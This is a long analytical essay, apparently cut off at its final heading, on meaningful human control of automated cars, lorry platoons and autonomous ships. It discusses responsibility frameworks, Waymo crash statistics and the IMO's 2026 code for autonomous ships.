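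Calvert and colleagues extend the scale of reasons to vehicles and infrastructure, because people build their reasons into both. Suppose a city council sets a low speed limit near a school to keep children safe. A road sign and a digital map show the limit, and the car's software caps its speed accordingly. The council's distant reason has then become a near constraint on the car. An engineer can use this framework to look for the step at which a reason fails to reach the car, such as a map that nobody has updated.

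The design process that goes with the framework is a loop. Society and government shape what designers build into the car, the car meets other traffic, and good or bad results lead to changes in the design or the law. Calvert and colleagues write the designers' aim as a formula:

reasons built into the driving system → human reasons + *b*

Here *b* is a safety margin for any mismatch between the two, such as extra time for a takeover or a request for the driver to confirm a manoeuvre. The formula has no units and nobody can calculate with it, but it reminds designers to allow for misjudging what people want.

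Designers and regulators can deliberately improve how the car behaves by changing the software, the training or the law. The driver and the software can also learn from experience, for instance by keeping a longer distance after a near miss. Such learning is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the account. Andreas Matthias introduced the problem of the responsibility gap in 2004 because he was concerned with machines that learn, whose makers may be unable to predict what they will do. A car that learns to behave better may therefore track human reasons more closely while becoming harder to trace to anyone who understands it.

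Attempts to quantify the account have made little progress. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a simulation in which an automated car gradually learned to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. The researchers had to assume many of the relationships in the model and could not express others mathematically, such as the influence of social values on acceptable risk. Most of the project's applications were desk studies and simulations, and the pandemic reduced its planned driving-simulator experiments to trials in which the lead researchers tested themselves.

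Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, complains that there are more and more interpretations of meaningful human control but no growing agreement among them. He reviews how researchers have used the concept in several fields, compares it with related concepts and derives principles meant to apply to any autonomous system. His framework divides a system into parts and matches them with the people and processes that influence them, from near or far. He criticises a recent autonomous weapons framework for including only the operator, when many other people influence what a weapon does.

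### Three lorries in a platoon

In a platoon, lorries drive close together and the rear ones brake automatically when the first sends a radio signal. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues examined platooning in a 2018 paper, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list it among the applications of meaningful human control. The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how the account applies to one case from start to finish.

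Three lorries travel at 22 metres per second (about 80 kilometres an hour), 15 metres apart, with a driver in each. If their brakes are equally good, each following lorry needs a gap at least as long as the distance it travels before its brakes act. The radio link takes 0.1 seconds, during which a lorry travels 2.2 metres. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the lorry travels 33 metres, more than twice the gap, so even an alert second driver cannot prevent a collision by braking. Whether the second lorry tracks the reason for not hitting the one in front therefore depends on the automated system.

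Other reasons conflict, as when the lead driver wants to overtake a slow van but a car is alongside the third lorry. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rules, the near wish to pull out gives way to the more distant rule against endangering others, so the platoon waits. The second driver wants to leave at the next exit, which conflicts only with the haulage company's plan to save fuel. If the software ranks the plan above the driver's wish because the plan is more distant, it will keep the driver in the platoon. Distance alone does not show that a reason is more important, so the software's designers have to decide whether a company's plan should override a driver's wish.

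Tracing depends on what people understand. The radio link fails in long tunnels. A software engineer at the manufacturer knows this but assumes the drivers are responsible for what happens there. The second driver accepts responsibility but believes the link always works. The company's fleet manager has a vague idea of both.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a method of scoring such cases from 0 to 5 on four aspects: whether anyone or anything exerts operational control, how far humans are involved, how well they understand the system and how well they understand their own responsibility. The assessor gives each aspect the highest score that any person achieves, and the lowest of the four scores is the overall result. A car that people can drive manually or automatically scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its result was 2.

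Suppose the platoon scores 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, and that its people score as follows.

| Person | Understands the platoon | Understands their own responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 5 | 1 |
| Second driver | 1 | 5 |
| Fleet manager | 2 | 2 |

The highest score in each of the two columns is 5, so the platoon's result is 4, the lowest of 5, 4, 5 and 5. This is too high because no single person has both kinds of understanding, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a responsibility gap. A better method would take the lower of each person's two scores, which gives 1, 1 and 2, and then use the highest of these, giving the platoon a score of 2.

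The company could close the gap by teaching the second driver about tunnels. If the driver's understanding rose to 4, the corrected result would too. But training would not shorten the driver's reaction time enough to make up for a failed link. The driver could fairly be held responsible for staying in the platoon at the entrance to a tunnel, just as the drunk driver is for drinking, but not for failing to brake inside the tunnel. The company would also have to give the driver a way to leave the platoon in time.

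### Whose reasons, and in what sense?

"Tracking reasons" is ambiguous. A reason can be what moves a person to act, such as a haulier's wish to save fuel. It can also be a consideration that counts for or against an action whether or not anyone involved cares about it, such as the danger to a motorist caught between two lorries.

The Delft writings use "reasons" in both senses. The tracking condition refers to relevant *moral* reasons, which suggests considerations with real moral weight. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. Santoni de Sio and colleagues count all of a person's intentions, goals and plans as reasons, whether or not they have moral weight.

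If reasons are whatever people happen to want, a platoon of vehicles that follows its owner's order to drive dangerously close together is under meaningful human control. It is not under such control if reasons are what actually justifies an action, but a vehicle could then track the right reasons without answering to anyone in particular, and its connection to human beings would be lost.

One way to repair the account is to have designers name the people whose actual intentions the vehicle must follow, and have regulators judge separately whether those intentions are acceptable. This agrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own statement that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. It also means that a finding of control does not prove that a vehicle is safe.

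Even a person's actual intentions can be hard to identify. Preliminary results from the Delft project suggested that drivers' intentions do not always match their behaviour. A car might then have to follow either what its driver says they want or what the driver usually does.

### Everybody's control or nobody's

An account that spreads control over drivers, designers, companies and regulators may imply that none of them has it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss two versions of this worry. In the "problem of many hands", so many people contribute to a decision that it becomes unclear who is responsible. In the "problem of many things", sensors, processors and software also affect one another, making it even harder to trace an outcome to a person.

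Delft researchers reply that tracing is meant to prevent this. At least one individual must understand both the system and their own responsibility, and it is not enough that a company or a society as a whole could have known better. Several people can control the same vehicle to different degrees, and each can answer for their own part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing not only identifies someone to blame after an accident but also requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent one.

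The reply works better for assigning blame than for preventing accidents. The one person who understands the system may be an engineer who approved the design years ago and has since left the company. That engineer may fairly be held responsible for a flaw in it, but cannot do anything about the lorries entering a tunnel this afternoon. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make the problem worse by allowing the two kinds of understanding to belong to the same "(group of) persons", since a group can know something that none of its members is expected to act on.

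Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that their framework does not determine how much control a person needs before they can fairly bear responsibility, and that their project did not specifically address how institutions would put the framework into practice. The framework therefore needs a separate rule that one known person or body is in charge at each moment. Such a rule is compatible with both tracking and tracing.

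### What would change on ships and in aircraft

Much of the detailed work on the account concerns cars. Calvert shortlisted seven safety-critical fields in which research on meaningful human control had begun, and judged defence, automated driving and healthcare the most advanced. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use aircraft as examples, and Calvert and colleagues look to aviation and shipping for lessons to apply to cars.

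When something went wrong with dynamic positioning, which holds a ship in place automatically, many alarms sounded at once and the displays gave operators no quick overview. Accident investigations found poor training and a poor understanding of how the whole system worked, which Calvert and colleagues regard as a failure of tracing. Tracking is also difficult at sea because maritime rules refer to "good seamanship", a standard that experienced officers recognise but that nobody has defined well enough to program.

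The ordering of reasons would also need to change. A shipping company's voyage plan is a more distant reason than a master's decision to slow down in bad weather, so a ship that followed Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules literally might overrule its master to keep to the schedule. The designers would have to build in the master's responsibility for safety as a still more distant reason that outranks the company's plan. In aviation, the order may even have to change from one moment to the next. Pilots normally defer to the collision-avoidance system, but they may overrule it when, for example, the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously ignoring it.

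Separate lanes are less promising at sea than on land, although Calvert and colleagues report that uncrewed survey vessels have worked well where there is little traffic and success does not depend on human intervention. They also cite Wróbel and colleagues (2017), who reviewed 100 shipping accidents and asked what would have happened if the ships had been autonomous. Groundings would have been less likely, but the consequences of a grounding or a fire would probably have been worse because nobody would have been aboard to deal with them. An autonomous ship may therefore track the reasons for avoiding a grounding better than a crewed ship does, but be much worse at tracking the reasons for limiting the damage afterwards.

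## The view that safety should rest on the machine and not on human rescue

The third view is that, given the weaknesses of human supervisors, nobody's life should depend on one stepping in. The machine should cope with its own failures, and people should do the work they have time for: deciding where it may operate, approving it, watching its record and withdrawing it if the record is bad.

Two independent arguments support this view. The practical argument relies on assurance, meaning evidence gathered in advance that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The conceptual argument holds that an operator cannot have real control over a highly autonomous system.

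### Direct and indirect control

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compared American policy on autonomous weapons and driverless cars between 2012 and 2018. Under what the paper calls direct control, a person operates the system or can override it, on site or remotely. Indirect control is how much people can trust the system's performance as a result of design, testing, legal compliance and data recording.

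Such trust needs grounds, because people can trust a machine without knowing anything about how it works. A passenger may trust a driverless taxi after fifty uneventful rides but have learned little from them about what the car does when a camera fails.

To justify relying on a driverless taxi without human rescue, its makers might first define the operational design domain, for example mapped streets in one city in any weather short of a flood. They work out what can go wrong there, from a dead sensor to a closed road, and show through analysis, simulation and trials that the car can reach a fallback state by itself each time. They also show that it detects when it is about to leave the domain. A regulator approves the car on those terms and checks afterwards that it performs as promised. The passenger has nothing to do, so the people who approve and monitor the car are the ones who need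 information, competence and the authority to act. They have weeks to make a decision that a driver would have to make in seconds.

The hardest step is showing that the list of possible failures is complete. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that nobody can exhaustively test software that learns in use, because its behaviour keeps changing. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues, who argue that claims of "ultra-high dependability" have a real chance of being wrong. They therefore consider it inevitable that companies start with a few vehicles and add more as long as nothing surprising happens. This approach is sensible, but the first passengers and the people around them bear some of the risk of gathering the evidence.

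Safety assurance can also have little substance when standards are voluntary or requirements can be waived. In the period Firlej and Taeihagh studied, federal guidance for cars relied on voluntary standards, and neither the federal government nor the states required the software to pass even the equivalent of a driver's eye test. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons required rigorous testing, but officials could seek a waiver in cases of "urgent military operational need".

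### The crash record of driverless taxis

The best evidence for the practical argument comes from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, whose Level 4 taxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, which eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises. Waymo also keeps a running total on its website. Di Lillo and colleagues compared insurance claims for the company, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results. The main outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. All four comparisons depend on mileage figures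 from Waymo.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted to where Waymo drives | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries; 96% fewer intersection crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without motorways | 68% fewer crashes that a reasonable person would report; 81% fewer injury crashes |
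| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | As for Kusano and colleagues | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |

Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes involving Waymo's cars, where human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 203. The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so chance alone cannot explain the difference. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of the other vehicle only twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

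This result depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the crash reports. Until 2025, American regulators made companies report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave over half of all crashes unreported. Three researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. If they had counted all 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.1.

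Teoh and colleagues may have sorted the crashes slightly generously, although they present their sorting as conservative. They counted 159 of the 736 crashes they judged, across all companies, as reportable, but their percentages imply that about 180 had some police involvement. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would only cut the reduction from 68 to about 64 per cent.

The estimated reduction also depends on the benchmark. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, whereas the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. The reduction is 90 per cent with Waymo's benchmark and about 76 per cent with the IIHS's. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to find a reasonable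 benchmark on which Waymo's cars do worse than people overall.

There is less evidence about other companies, because they publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, therefore compares the types of crash instead of the rates. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into someone else about 12 times for every 100 times that someone ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The ratio is similar without the dominant operator, at 14 to 100, but the confidence interval then runs from 0 to 45. This method cannot show whether any of these vehicles crash less often than people do.

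### What the record leaves open

Fatal crashes are too rare for the IIHS data to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the areas studied, which would mean 1.1 over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but cars exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Waymo's longer record is more informative. Its published figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58, although the headline figures do not separate deaths from serious injuries.

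Streetsblog USA (2026) called the bar set by human drivers "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues concede that their benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The insurance data partly address this criticism, since Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent cars with modern driver assistance. None of these studies compared the taxis with sober, attentive drivers only.

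Driverless taxis also have better injury figures partly because they are often empty. This puts fewer people at risk, which is a benefit but not evidence of better driving. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car was empty. Jang found that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a fairly severe crash injured someone.

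Companies partly control the crash record because they write the descriptions of their own vehicles' crashes. Jang found that a language model's coding of these descriptions matched the physical contact data in only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. Cruise, a rival to Waymo, withdrew its driverless cars in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The regulator later settled with Cruise over its incomplete reporting of the crash.

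This view relies on monitoring, because a dangerous system can be withdrawn in time only if someone notices the danger soon enough. The difficulty of doing so is a more serious weakness than any dispute over percentages. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a software fault that doubled the rate of police-reportable crashes would raise them from about 21 to 43 a month, which a regulator could spot quickly with good data. A fault that doubled crashes with serious injuries would raise them from about one to two in six months, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Outside researchers are much slower still. The IIHS study appeared in July 2026 and covers crashes up to December 2024. The institute's president, David Harkey, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system "isn't good enough to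 allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### The argument that control and autonomy conflict

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, argue from what control is and not from crash data. Three of the four work at the German Aerospace Center. Their argument has five steps:

1. Autonomous systems can create responsibility gaps, and meaningful human control is the only answer to them that anyone has developed.
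2. It requires an operator who is significantly involved in the system's decisions and has the expertise to evaluate them.
3. The reason for using highly autonomous systems is to take the operator out, because the machine promises to be faster, more accurate and safer, and because the crew no longer has to face the dangers of the sea.
4. Bringing the operator back therefore forces a choice. If the operator properly assesses the decisions, the system loses performance. If it keeps its performance, the operator approves whatever appears on the screen.
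5. Meaningful human control is therefore incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy.

Remote control is harder at sea because ships have limited bandwidth and radio hardly works under water. Sound works there, but it travels at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message to an underwater vehicle 15 kilometres away takes 10 seconds and the reply another 10. An operator ashore also misses the odd noises and vibrations that a crew would notice. Albrecht and colleagues accept that such an operator may still be able to intervene meaningfully, but with some loss of safety.

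They argue that people should give up full autonomy where responsibility is non-negotiable, as they believe it is for weapons, and use software that supports human decisions instead. Where the ethical stakes are lower and a system is demonstrably safe, they think other kinds of governance can replace meaningful human control.

### Where the argument holds

The first step is too strong, because the Delft account's tracing condition also offers an answer to responsibility gaps. Albrecht and colleagues cite that account but reserve the term "meaningful human control" for people close to individual decisions. They exclude anyone who decides only when and how to use a system, whom they call a "human in command". Much of the conclusion follows from this definition alone. Their dispute with the Delft researchers over the definition is about responsibility, and the limits of autonomous ships cannot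 settle it.

The third step is partly a forecast. Albrecht and colleagues say that current products and demonstrators still rely on the operator as a safeguard, and that machines are likely to outperform people "at some point in the future".

The forced choice in the fourth step depends on how much time is available. If a cargo ship's system proposes a new course 20 minutes before the ship would pass close to another vessel, nothing is lost if the master takes two minutes to check it. A car with one second to brake cannot wait for a human, and neither can an underwater vehicle whose link to its operator has a 20-second delay. The argument is therefore strong for fast decisions and slow links, but weak for much of the surface shipping that Albrecht and colleagues discuss. They also accept that monitoring may be enough in less sensitive settings, and a person who monitors does not have to assess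 every decision.

Their exception for safe systems is the weakest part of their argument. They say that responsibility gaps matter particularly where human well-being is at stake, but also that once a vehicle is demonstrably safe, it is hard to name any remaining ethical barrier. Both statements apply to a driverless passenger ferry, one of their own examples. If a very safe ferry causes a drowning, the family will still want to know who is responsible, and they cannot learn that from the low accident rate. Shipping companies that follow the International Maritime Organization's code could not rely on the exception anyway, because they would still need a human master.

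### Cases nobody foresaw

People who want a human in charge to be able to step in can accept all of Waymo's favourable safety figures and still object. The averages apply to the conditions in which they were measured, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the taxis drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The averages also don't show who may decide what to do when a vehicle meets something new. According to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The car hit nobody, but somebody needed the authority and the means to move it. Such incidents rarely appear in the federal crash data.

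The assurance side's best answer is that a stationary car gives a remote assistant time to think, so human judgement can help without anyone's survival depending on a quick reaction. Waymo does use remote assistants, so its crash record reflects the performance of both the cars and the people assisting them. However, two minutes is still a long delay for an ambulance, and the answer does not apply to an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop and wait for help.

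The Delft researchers can object that assurance is itself human control, exercised earlier. Firlej and Taeihagh call it "control-by-design". When officials refuse to approve a car for roads it cannot handle, human reasons shape where it goes, just as they do when a city gives a shuttle its own lane. Supporters of assurance can accept this with little change to their position, but whoever approves the car then has to meet the tracing condition.

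Control exercised earlier is also hard to correct at the moment of danger. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) mentions that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta when its cars had trouble with floods. A suspension protects later passengers, but a car that has already reached the water has to get through safely without help or be helped by someone who can still act.

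## What the rules for ships require

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The code mostly follows the view that the person in charge must be able to step in, but it also relies on the ship to keep itself safe when that person cannot. The code is not binding, so its provisions mostly use the word "should". It gains force when the country that registers a ship, called the flag state, uses it to decide whether the ship may sail.

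### Which ships the code covers

The code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and to the remote operations centres that run them. Chapter 2 of the code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The code also does not cover passenger ships, so the driverless ferry that Albrecht and colleagues use as an example would need other rules. IMO invites governments to apply the code to ships below 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable.

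The code applies to a ship only if the technology supports or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, and the flag state's maritime authority concludes that the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient. Extensive automation alone is not enough. The code applies function by function, so it can cover the navigation of a ship that still has engineers aboard.

To be approved, an automated ship must meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Part II of the code sets out principles that apply to every approval, including principles on human oversight, the master and data logs. Part III sets goals for particular functions, such as navigation and the data link, and a flag state can agree to waive chapters of it. Part II calls for a means to override, but the detailed standard for the override is in Part III.

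To get approval, a company describes how the ship will operate, assesses the risks and tests the systems. The ship then receives a safety certificate, and a remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. A flag state may issue provisional certificates, which let a ship start operating while the tests continue.

### Information and time

Under paragraph 8.7.1, the crew and remote operators responsible for a ship should be able to supervise the system, understand its outputs, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it if required. Under paragraph 8.7.4, they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume responsibility.

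Chapter 10 sets software requirements based on these abilities. Paragraph 10.4 calls for software that people can explain at every stage of its life and for all its decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out much machine learning, because even the developers of a neural network often cannot explain why it classified a particular object as a buoy. Leite Neves da Luz suggests a more practical reading, in which an explanation is enough if it lets the master judge whether an output is reliable within the operational design domain. For example, a display might show that fog has obscured the cameras' view and that the classification now depends on radar alone.

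Paragraph 10.7, on controllability, deals more directly with what an operator needs from minute to minute. It calls for accurate, timely and unambiguous information, indicators of how each task is progressing and, where necessary, confirmation of the operator's actions. Paragraph 18.2.4 adds that remote operators should know the state of the data link, which systems they can control and where control currently lies.

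Chapter 13 sets out principles for alerts that would help with the floods of alarms that operators of dynamic positioning systems have faced. If practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, which should give the operator enough information to choose a response. Only the operator in charge of the task should handle the alert, though other stations may display it, and the master should receive alerts at all times. The examples include an alert when a critical system is about to leave its operational design domain, which gives the operator more time than an alert after the event. A station that handles several ships should group alerts by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to another station. The code sets no limit on how many ships one operator may handle.

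It also gives no figure for "ample time", but the time available in a particular encounter is easy to calculate. If two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, the distance between them shrinks at 30 knots. An alert at 6 nautical miles gives the operator 12 minutes (6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 hours) before the ships meet, and an alert at 2 nautical miles gives 4 minutes. If the operator needs the ten minutes that Johnsen and Park allow for a crisis, the first alert leaves two minutes for the ship to turn and the second comes too late.

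A flag state could ask for such calculations before approving a ship. As a related safeguard, the code's second annex suggests limiting how many other ships may be within six nautical miles in certain scenarios.

### Means and fitness

People should be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. Under paragraph 16.5, the override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it controls, so that a frozen navigation computer cannot prevent an officer from taking over. This independence is not enough for an operator ashore, however, because the override command cannot reach the ship while the data link is down.

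The code leaves slower decisions to the master, who usually has time to make them. Software may draw up a voyage plan, but the master has to approve it. During the voyage, the software can alter course to avoid a collision, as long as it follows the international collision regulations, and it should alert the master when conditions require departing from the plan.

Paragraph 14.4.2 covers the fitness of remote operators. Their qualifications should be at least equal to those under the STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training. They also need training in remote operations, emergency drills and familiarity with each ship assigned to them. Companies should allow for fatigue and rest when they set crew numbers, and should design watchkeeping duties "to maintain operational attentiveness". The code does not explain how to keep operators attentive during uneventful night watches.

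Governments have not yet agreed on the details of training. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one delegation argued that there was too little experience to decide whether a remote operations centre could count as an extension of the bridge. If it does, the existing watchkeeping rules may apply ashore. The final text lets each flag state decide. The committee postponed a Saudi Arabian proposal on human-automation interaction to a trial period. It plans to issue guidance during that period and binding standards later. Until then, two flag states can both follow the code but set different requirements for people supervising identical ships.

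Paragraph 14.5.1 also lets a flag state count remote work as sea service when operators renew their certificates. This makes it easier to keep experienced staff ashore, but some of them may eventually have to judge a rough sea from a camera image after years without being at sea themselves.

### Responsibility and record

Paragraph 8.7.3 requires a human master for every ship in every mode of operation and adds that the master should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Only one master may be responsible for a ship at a time, but this rule does not limit each master to one ship. A centre that operates several ships needs a staffing document for each ship and an overall watch plan that every flag state concerned has approved.

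When command passes to a remote operations centre or from one centre to another, paragraph 14.2.1.15 gives the incoming master time to understand the situation and get to know the ship before assuming responsibility. Under paragraph 18.2.5, which covers the technical side of the transfer, two places should never be able to control the ship at once, displays aboard and ashore should show which place has control, and the ship should not be without control during the transfer. Both provisions are necessary because control can pass between consoles in a second, while the incoming master may need much longer to understand the situation.

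The committee decided against separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks for now. A master ashore will depend on watchkeepers, as a master at sea does. Companies will have to determine for themselves which decisions a watchkeeper may make alone.

Leite Neves da Luz stresses that the code assigns responsibility for operating the ship and does not determine legal liability. The code also calls for software that auditors can trace to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. This provision resembles the tracing condition of the Delft account but is weaker, because a company can meet it even if none of its employees understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

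Under paragraph 9.10, the ship's systems should log enough data to restore a complete record of its operation, including remote operations and automated decisions. Companies should keep these data for at least 30 days and give them to investigators on request. The usual rules on voyage data recorders, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply.

Keeping data for thirty days should be enough after a collision, because investigators will hear about it immediately, but it is short for near misses. If operators override the same fault in March and again in May, the data from March may be gone by the time anyone notices the pattern.

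### A voyage that loses its link

The ship and events in this example are invented, but the states are those in the code. A container ship with nobody aboard is travelling along a coast at 12 knots. Software navigates while an operator in a centre ashore supervises over a satellite link, with a mobile network as backup. The ship's approved operational envelope, which describes its overall capabilities and limits, allows this only while the centre can reach the ship.

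| Event | State of the ship | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Both links work | Normal operation | The software navigates and the operator supervises |
| The satellite link fails | Degraded state | The mobile network takes over and the operator receives an alert |
| The mobile network also fails | Fallback state | The ship slows down, leaves the shipping lane and anchors |
| The anchor drags towards a wind farm | Beyond the fallback state | The contingency plan starts, and the centre calls the coastguard and a tug |
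| The satellite link returns and the tug has secured the ship | Recovery | The master checks the ship's position and condition before it resumes the voyage |

Paragraph 17.2.5 requires the connection to keep its capacity after a single failure. If capacity falls anyway, the ship should send the most important data first. For example, the designers might rank the ship's position and alarms above video.

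The second failure takes the ship outside its operational envelope, so it has to carry out its fallback response without help. The anchor should therefore work without a command from shore, and the machinery should tolerate the loss of the link. Until the ship reaches the fallback state, it may be in what the code defines as an "unsafe state". If the software waits two minutes for the link to return, a ship moving at 12 knots travels about 740 metres before it begins to respond. A shorter wait would reduce this distance, but the ship might then leave the shipping lane after every brief interruption.

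Under paragraph 8.4.5, a ship entering a fallback state should be capable of notifying its remote operators. This ship cannot do so, because the loss of its link to them caused the fallback. The operators know only that contact has been lost and have to rely on the approved documents to predict what the ship will do. The requirement to define and test fallback responses in advance is therefore especially important for a ship with nobody aboard.

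The same loss of contact may lead to a fallback state on one ship but not on another. Paragraph 17.2.8 allows different connection requirements for different parts of a voyage. If a company persuaded its flag state that a ship in open ocean can safely navigate for an hour without a link, losing the link for an hour there would be within the operational envelope. How long a ship may sail without a link therefore depends less on the code than on what its flag state approves.

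### Can people always be ready to take over?

While the ship is out of contact, its master ashore remains responsible but cannot intervene. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 8.7.2, under which the crew and remote operators in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

The code defines autonomous equipment as equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Such equipment can comply with paragraph 8.7.2, because a person can watch software navigate without intervening and still be ready to take over. It conflicts with the paragraph when nobody is watching, because an operator who is asleep or busy with another ship is not prepared to take over navigation in the middle of an encounter. The code also calls for an effective watch, which people may keep from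 ashore, and this supports the strict reading.

Yet two of the paragraph's terms set a standard that no ship can meet. "Always" allows no exception for a lost link, although the code contains several provisions for that case. "Without risk" is also impossible, since even a handover between two officers on the same bridge carries some risk. Other parts of the code set more realistic standards. Paragraph 10.7 calls for a takeover within a time that "minimizes risk", and a fallback state should not create an "intolerable" risk.

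A more workable rule would compare the time a person needs with the time the function allows. Suppose a cooling pump fails and the engine can run safely for another 30 minutes. An on-call engineer who needs 10 minutes to reach a console and 5 to understand the fault still has 15 minutes to act, so nobody needs to watch the pump continuously. Many conventional ships already leave their engine rooms unattended for long periods on this principle. But in the head-on encounter with an alert at 2 nautical miles, the same engineer would reach the console 6 minutes after the ships had met.

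On this reading, paragraph 8.7.2 permits a company to leave some functions unattended, but not navigation near other ships unless the flag state accepts the ship's own fallback as a substitute for a human takeover. The code clearly allows that substitute when the link is lost, but it does not specify whether a company may also plan to rely on it, for instance by leaving the operations centre unstaffed at night. Anyone designing a ship on the principle that safety should rest on the machine would need to know whether this is permitted.

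### Control under the law of the sea

The code is voluntary, but Leite Neves da Luz argues that binding law already requires real control. He cites Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires every state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships flying its flag and to ensure that each has a properly qualified master and officers in charge. The convention does not make the master's legal authority depend on being on the bridge, so in his view the master may work ashore, but only if the arrangement as a whole still provides qualified and effective control. A flag state can use the code's provisions on approval, staffing, data links and overrides to show that the arrangement meets this condition.

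Article 94 refers to generally accepted international regulations, and a voluntary code does not automatically count as one. The argument that Article 94 requires human control also needs more support, because the control it describes is a state's authority over a ship, including the power to inspect it and discipline its officers. A state could exercise all of that authority over a ship whose master had a useless override. The duty to put a qualified master in charge connects the state's authority to the master's control, but only if "in charge" means being able to direct the ship in practice. That interpretation is reasonable, though Article 94 does not state it.

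The argument is stronger for Article 98, which concerns a specific act. States must require the masters of their ships to help people in danger at sea and, when they learn of someone in distress, to go to the rescue as fast as possible if this can reasonably be expected of them. If the ship is not equipped for a rescue, the capability gap he warns of becomes a problem under binding law.

Governments considered exempting crewless ships from rescuing people at sea but decided against it. A summary by the classification society DNV, published by Marine Link, lists this among the key decisions of an earlier committee session. Chapter 21 of the code therefore calls for each ship to have a rescue plan, equipment that people can use safely without a crew, and somewhere safe for survivors to stay. Survivors should also be able to talk to the remote operations centre.

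Under paragraph 14.2.1.12, the master should be physically aboard if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this means that a crewless ship that rescues three people from a life raft needs a master aboard, who may be hundreds of miles away. The drafters cannot have intended this, because it contradicts the provision of a line to the centre for survivors, who would have little need for one if the master were aboard. An exception for rescued people would solve the problem.

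A remotely operated ship may be registered in one country (the flag state), have its master in a second and be sailing in the waters of a third (the coastal state). The flag state has some leverage over a foreign operations centre because it can withdraw the separate certificate for each ship. The certificate does not settle what the coastal state may demand. During the committee's debate, one state reserved the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters and raised the possibility of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ones.

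### The path to a binding code

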